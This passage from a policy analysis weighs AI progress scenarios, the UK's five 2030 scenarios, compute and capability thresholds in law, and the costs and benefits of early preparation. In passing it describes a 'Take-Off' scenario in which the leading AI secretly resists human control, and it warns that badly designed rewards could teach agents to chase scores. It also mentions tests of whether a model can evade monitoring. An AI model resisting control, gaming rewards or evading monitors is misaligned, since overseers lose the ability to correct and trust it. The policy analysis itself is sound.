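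| Accelerates | Most or all mental work, at least as well as people | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month |

These are 24-hour days. A 24-day task is therefore 576 hours of work, or more than fourteen 40-hour weeks.

Each path has a precedent. The speed of airliners rose sharply between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Discoveries of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate. These examples don't show how likely each path is for AI.

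The main argument for a stall or slowdown was that training AI on problems with checkable answers might not make it much better at other work. The main argument for continued progress was that companies could probably keep expanding their computing power until 2030. Acceleration depended partly on how much AI helps programmers, and the evidence on that conflicted. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, AI increased the number of tasks developers completed by 26%, but in a separate trial it slowed experienced developers by about 20%.

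Hobbs and colleagues call all four paths plausible and give no probabilities. Their experts mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", but had little confidence in their predictions. The accelerating path depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure the team calls "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that AI would reach that path's 2030 level in 2027 if the figure were 30%, or in 2034 if it were 3%.

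### The UK's five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, covers jobs, security and international relations as well as AI capability. The office developed its method for an earlier set of scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most informative.

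For the 2026 set, the office added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote all the evidence. The table shows the office's scores, from 1 to 5, for four of the six uncertainties. A higher security score means AI is easier to control and harder to misuse.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Adoption is as fast as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Electrification |
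| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | The internet |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | Smartphones |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | No precedent |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | No precedent |

In the scenarios Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. In both, AI writes nearly all code, but people are still better at open-ended work. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take a person a month or more. In Take-Off, AI beats experts at virtually all mental work from 2029, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

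The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but very different economies. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, wages rise and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, firms replace their staff, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit goes abroad. Even if a finance ministry knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030, it would not know whether to expect a boom or a shortfall in tax revenue.

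The five scenarios leave out an important combination, rapid gains in capability with slow adoption. Adoption scores at least 4 in every scenario where capability keeps rising quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect most workplaces to change slowly despite rapid gains in capability. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that this could happen, but a department that tests its plans only against these scenarios won't prepare for it.

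The office's study gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios. This avoids false precision, but readers may assume that all five are equally likely, or that a slowdown is twice as likely as a take-off because two scenarios describe a slowdown and only one describes a take-off. The scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new. They are meant for testing policies, and the worst of them describe outcomes that those policies should prevent.

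Several scenarios changed considerably from the 2023 version. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the office no longer thought AI was likely to clearly disappoint. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1, which gave the new set a second slowdown scenario. The office merged two scenarios about dangerous advanced AI into Take-Off, making room for Augmented Growth, a more hopeful future. Transformation Economy's adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because AI can hardly displace large numbers of workers unless most firms use it.

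### The slower paths after 2026

AI exceeded the OECD's stalled path in February 2026, the month the paper came out. That path allows for a software horizon of four hours in 2030, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and the low end of METR's range for it was five hours. The "slows" path reaches 48 hours in mid-2030, and METR has already put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. Even the accelerating path would not pass 40 hours until about September 2027.

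These comparisons apply only to software test tasks, and AI does much worse on real research tasks. Progress could also stall tomorrow, but at a much higher level than Hobbs and colleagues described.

The UK's slower scenarios have a similar problem. Their lowest capability score describes AI that supports scientific discoveries but cannot make breakthroughs by itself, yet OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three months after the report came out. Other parts of the description still fit, such as AI's weakness at open-ended work. A department could therefore keep Slow Burn as a scenario of slow adoption, but should raise the AI capability it assumes.

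Scenarios go out of date quickly because officials take a long time to publish them. The UK office drafted its first set in 2023 but published it in April 2025, after reasoning models had appeared. Hobbs and colleagues' evidence was about four months old at publication, and METR recently estimated that the horizon doubles in less time than that. A short update every few months might be more useful than a thorough report every few years.

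### What each expectation recommends

If progress is gradual, a government can regulate AI separately in each sector, as the 2016 Stanford panel advised. Each regulator can run small trials and tighten the rules when something goes wrong. The White House also concluded in 2016 that worries about general AI should have little effect on current policy. This approach assumes problems will appear on a small scale first, while there is still time to correct them.

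If progress may be sudden, a government needs to know what AI systems can do before companies release them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three kinds of figures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk staff.

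Voluntary access has limits. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence from its assessment, but not to publish that evidence. A law could instead let government inspectors see confidential data and require them to keep it secret, as tax inspectors do. Ministers could then act on the evidence even if the public never saw it.

Emergency powers would let a government order a company, within hours, to withdraw a model, stop a training run or hand over information. Legislators need to grant these powers in advance, because a parliament that starts drafting a law after an incident may take months. They can limit the danger of abuse by requiring a court to review each order quickly and by making orders expire unless the government renews them.

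Limits on development go further, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes those Anthropic has adopted or proposed. The company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It also wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, so a 90-day wait would give testers most of a doubling period to study a model before it helped build the next.

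Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and the company decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day rule. This is a good reason to doubt that a voluntary pause shows restraint. A legally required pause would need inspectors who can see the training schedule and a definition of safety research that companies do not write themselves.

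### When early preparation pays

Neither set of scenarios includes probabilities, but a government may not need precise ones. It can ask how likely sudden progress would have to be for early preparation to be worth the cost.

Suppose early preparation costs $3 billion (all figures here are invented). If progress is gradual, the preparation turns out to be unnecessary. If progress is sudden, an unprepared country suffers $50 billion of damage and a prepared one $20 billion.

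| Policy | Total cost if progress is gradual | Total cost if progress is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare early | $3 billion | $23 billion |
| Wait | $0 | $50 billion |

If p is the probability of sudden progress, preparing costs 3 + 20p billion dollars on average and waiting costs 50p billion. The two cost the same when p is 10%, and preparing is cheaper when p is higher. At 30%, preparing costs $9 billion on average and waiting costs $15 billion. At 5%, waiting is cheaper, at $2.5 billion compared with $4 billion for preparing.

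The break-even probability is the cost of preparing divided by the damage that preparation prevents, here $3 billion divided by $30 billion. It therefore rises if preparation costs more or works less well. It also rises if a government that waits may get a warning in time. The last two rows below assume that after a warning, the government can prepare at the same cost and with the same benefit.

| Assumption changed | Preparing early pays if the chance of sudden progress is above |
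|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Lost innovation raises the cost to $9 billion | 30% |
| Preparation prevents only $10 billion of damage | 30% |
| Waiting brings a timely warning half the time | 18% |
| Waiting brings a timely warning 80% of the time | 36% |

Christiano gave a fast transition a one-in-three chance, and even that would justify preparing early in every row except the last. People who disagree about AI may therefore agree on a policy if their probabilities fall on the same side of the break-even point.

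Advance warning makes a large difference to governments, and whether progress is gradual or sudden matters mostly because it affects how much warning they get. A steeper trend gives officials some time to react if they are watching the right measure, whereas a jump inside one company may give them none. Better monitoring makes it safer to delay the more expensive measures. If a warning were certain to come in time, governments would have no reason to pay for those measures early.

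This calculation treats all losses as money that a country can eventually recover. If sudden progress might cause people to lose control of AI permanently, a government could reasonably prepare even when waiting is better on average, much as a household insures against a fire that probably won't happen.

### Measures that help in either case

The Government Office for Science recommends testing each policy against all five scenarios and looking for actions that help in several of them. Defences against cyberattacks do well in this test because criminals or hostile states misuse AI in every scenario, and the damage is smallest where defenders keep up. The resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as repairing hospital software, are therefore useful even to someone who rejects their forecast. Moving to quantum-resistant encryption is similarly useful, because the data needs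 protection whether quantum computers improve steadily or not.

Help for people who lose office jobs also passes the test, because some people lose these jobs in all five scenarios. In four of them, many have to accept lower pay.

| Measure | Use if progress is gradual | Use if progress is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in government | They help regulators write better rules | They can quickly judge an unfamiliar system |
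| Defences for software and biology | They reduce today's crime and accidents | They limit the harm from a new ability |
| Compulsory reports of serious incidents | They show which rules need changing | They may give the first warning |
| Income support and retraining | They help the first people affected | They are running before mass layoffs begin |
| Outside testing of leading models | It builds a record of steady improvement | It may find a dangerous skill before release |

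The size of a programme still matters. A retraining scheme for 50,000 people would be useful in Slow Burn but hardly noticeable in Take-Off. Governments can partly solve this by building systems that are easy to expand, such as a benefit whose budget rises automatically with unemployment.

Policy on open-weight models, which anyone can download, is harder because its effects differ between scenarios. In Open Frontier, these models give small firms cheap access to AI, but they also help criminals and are hard to monitor. A government preparing for this scenario might restrict the most dangerous ones. In Transformation Economy, two American companies control nearly the whole market and open models are about 18 months behind, so the same restrictions could make the country even more dependent on those companies. A department has to judge which problem is more likely or more serious.

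### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws already contain triggers, measurable thresholds that impose extra duties when crossed. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

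Legislators had good reasons to choose training compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so both the developer and the regulator know in advance whether the law will apply. Using compute also avoids having to agree on how to test intelligence. And because more compute had generally produced more capable models, a high threshold seemed likely to catch the most dangerous systems while exempting small firms.

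In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and quotes Anthropic's statement that many models used "considerably less". By compute alone, most of that year's Claude models would therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. In a reply to the post, however, Vladimir Nesov points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶.

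The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish drew the same lesson for regulation, saying that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

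Lowering the threshold tenfold would help only temporarily. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months. At the threefold rate that Genewein and colleagues used, this would take about 25 months. If a legislature spends two years debating the new threshold, it may be out of date by the time the law takes effect.

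The same trend makes secret training easier. A widely used AI chip, Nvidia's H100, can perform roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and one of 10²⁵ needs about 2,900. Inspectors can find a site with 29,000 chips fairly easily, but many ordinary data centres have a few thousand. A proposal called Plan A would allow companies to publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN worries that if much smaller clusters are enough, publishing them could spread dangerous capabilities to places nobody is watching.

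### Thresholds based on capability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different measure in November. Companies would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss alone would be a poor limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

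| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that such a limit, though meant to make AI safer, might lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the rewards were badly designed, this could teach agents to chase scores or pursue goals their developers did not intend.

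Kaplan would instead combine several measures. Companies would test each finished model's general ability and whether it could evade monitoring. They would also track how much AI was speeding up their research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and each company would wait before using a new model to develop its successor. The wait covers a gap in rules that apply only at public release, since a model can speed up research inside a company long before customers see it.

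Many developers already promise to act when a model reaches a particular capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers decide in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. To test for this ability, researchers can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

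Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, points out that such commitments suit people with very different beliefs about AI progress. Someone who thinks a dangerous ability is thirty years away can accept a strict rule that takes effect only when a model has it, and the same rule gives timely protection to someone who expects the ability next year. Sixteen companies signed commitments of this general kind at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

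But the commitments depend on capability tests, and Open Philanthropy does not think the tests are on track to be good enough to support them. The tests also come late, since nobody can test a model before it exists. They can miss abilities that appear only with better tools or instructions, and developers have a reason to choose lenient tests. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, which is a serious problem for any law that depends on measuring them.

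A law could use training compute to decide which models need testing and capability to decide which duties apply. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million in computing, so a threshold at that level would exempt most start-ups. Regulators would need the power to include a smaller model if tests or incidents showed that it was dangerous. The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission this power, and the criteria for using it include a model's abilities and number of users as well as its training compute.

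### The case against acting early

Early action has drawbacks even if a government prepares for the right future. Tests, audits and delays take money and skilled staff, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones. A three-month wait also postpones any benefits from a model, which might include finding software flaws before criminals do.

Many opponents of limits on American AI fear losing the lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown would shrink the lead less than most people assume. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, their Chinese rivals would have less to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated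 research would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are uncertain, and Chinese companies could still steal secrets or use American chips.

Governments that write rules early can also target the wrong risk. A government that acted on the 2016 Stanford report might have spent a decade retraining taxi and truck drivers, while AI first affected programmers and customer-service staff. In the invented example above, if preparation had only a one-in-three chance of addressing the right danger, the break-even probability would rise from 10% to 30%. This objection applies most to detailed rules for a particular technology and less to general expertise or a fund that officials can redirect.

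Lock-in makes such mistakes last longer. Companies build their products around a rule, officials build careers on enforcing it, and firms that already comply may defend it because it keeps out competitors. Emergency powers carry a more serious risk because a government could use them against critics or to favour one company over another.

Legislators can reduce lock-in by deciding in advance how a rule can be updated. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold without a new act of parliament. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but this process is slower because legislators still have to pass any change.
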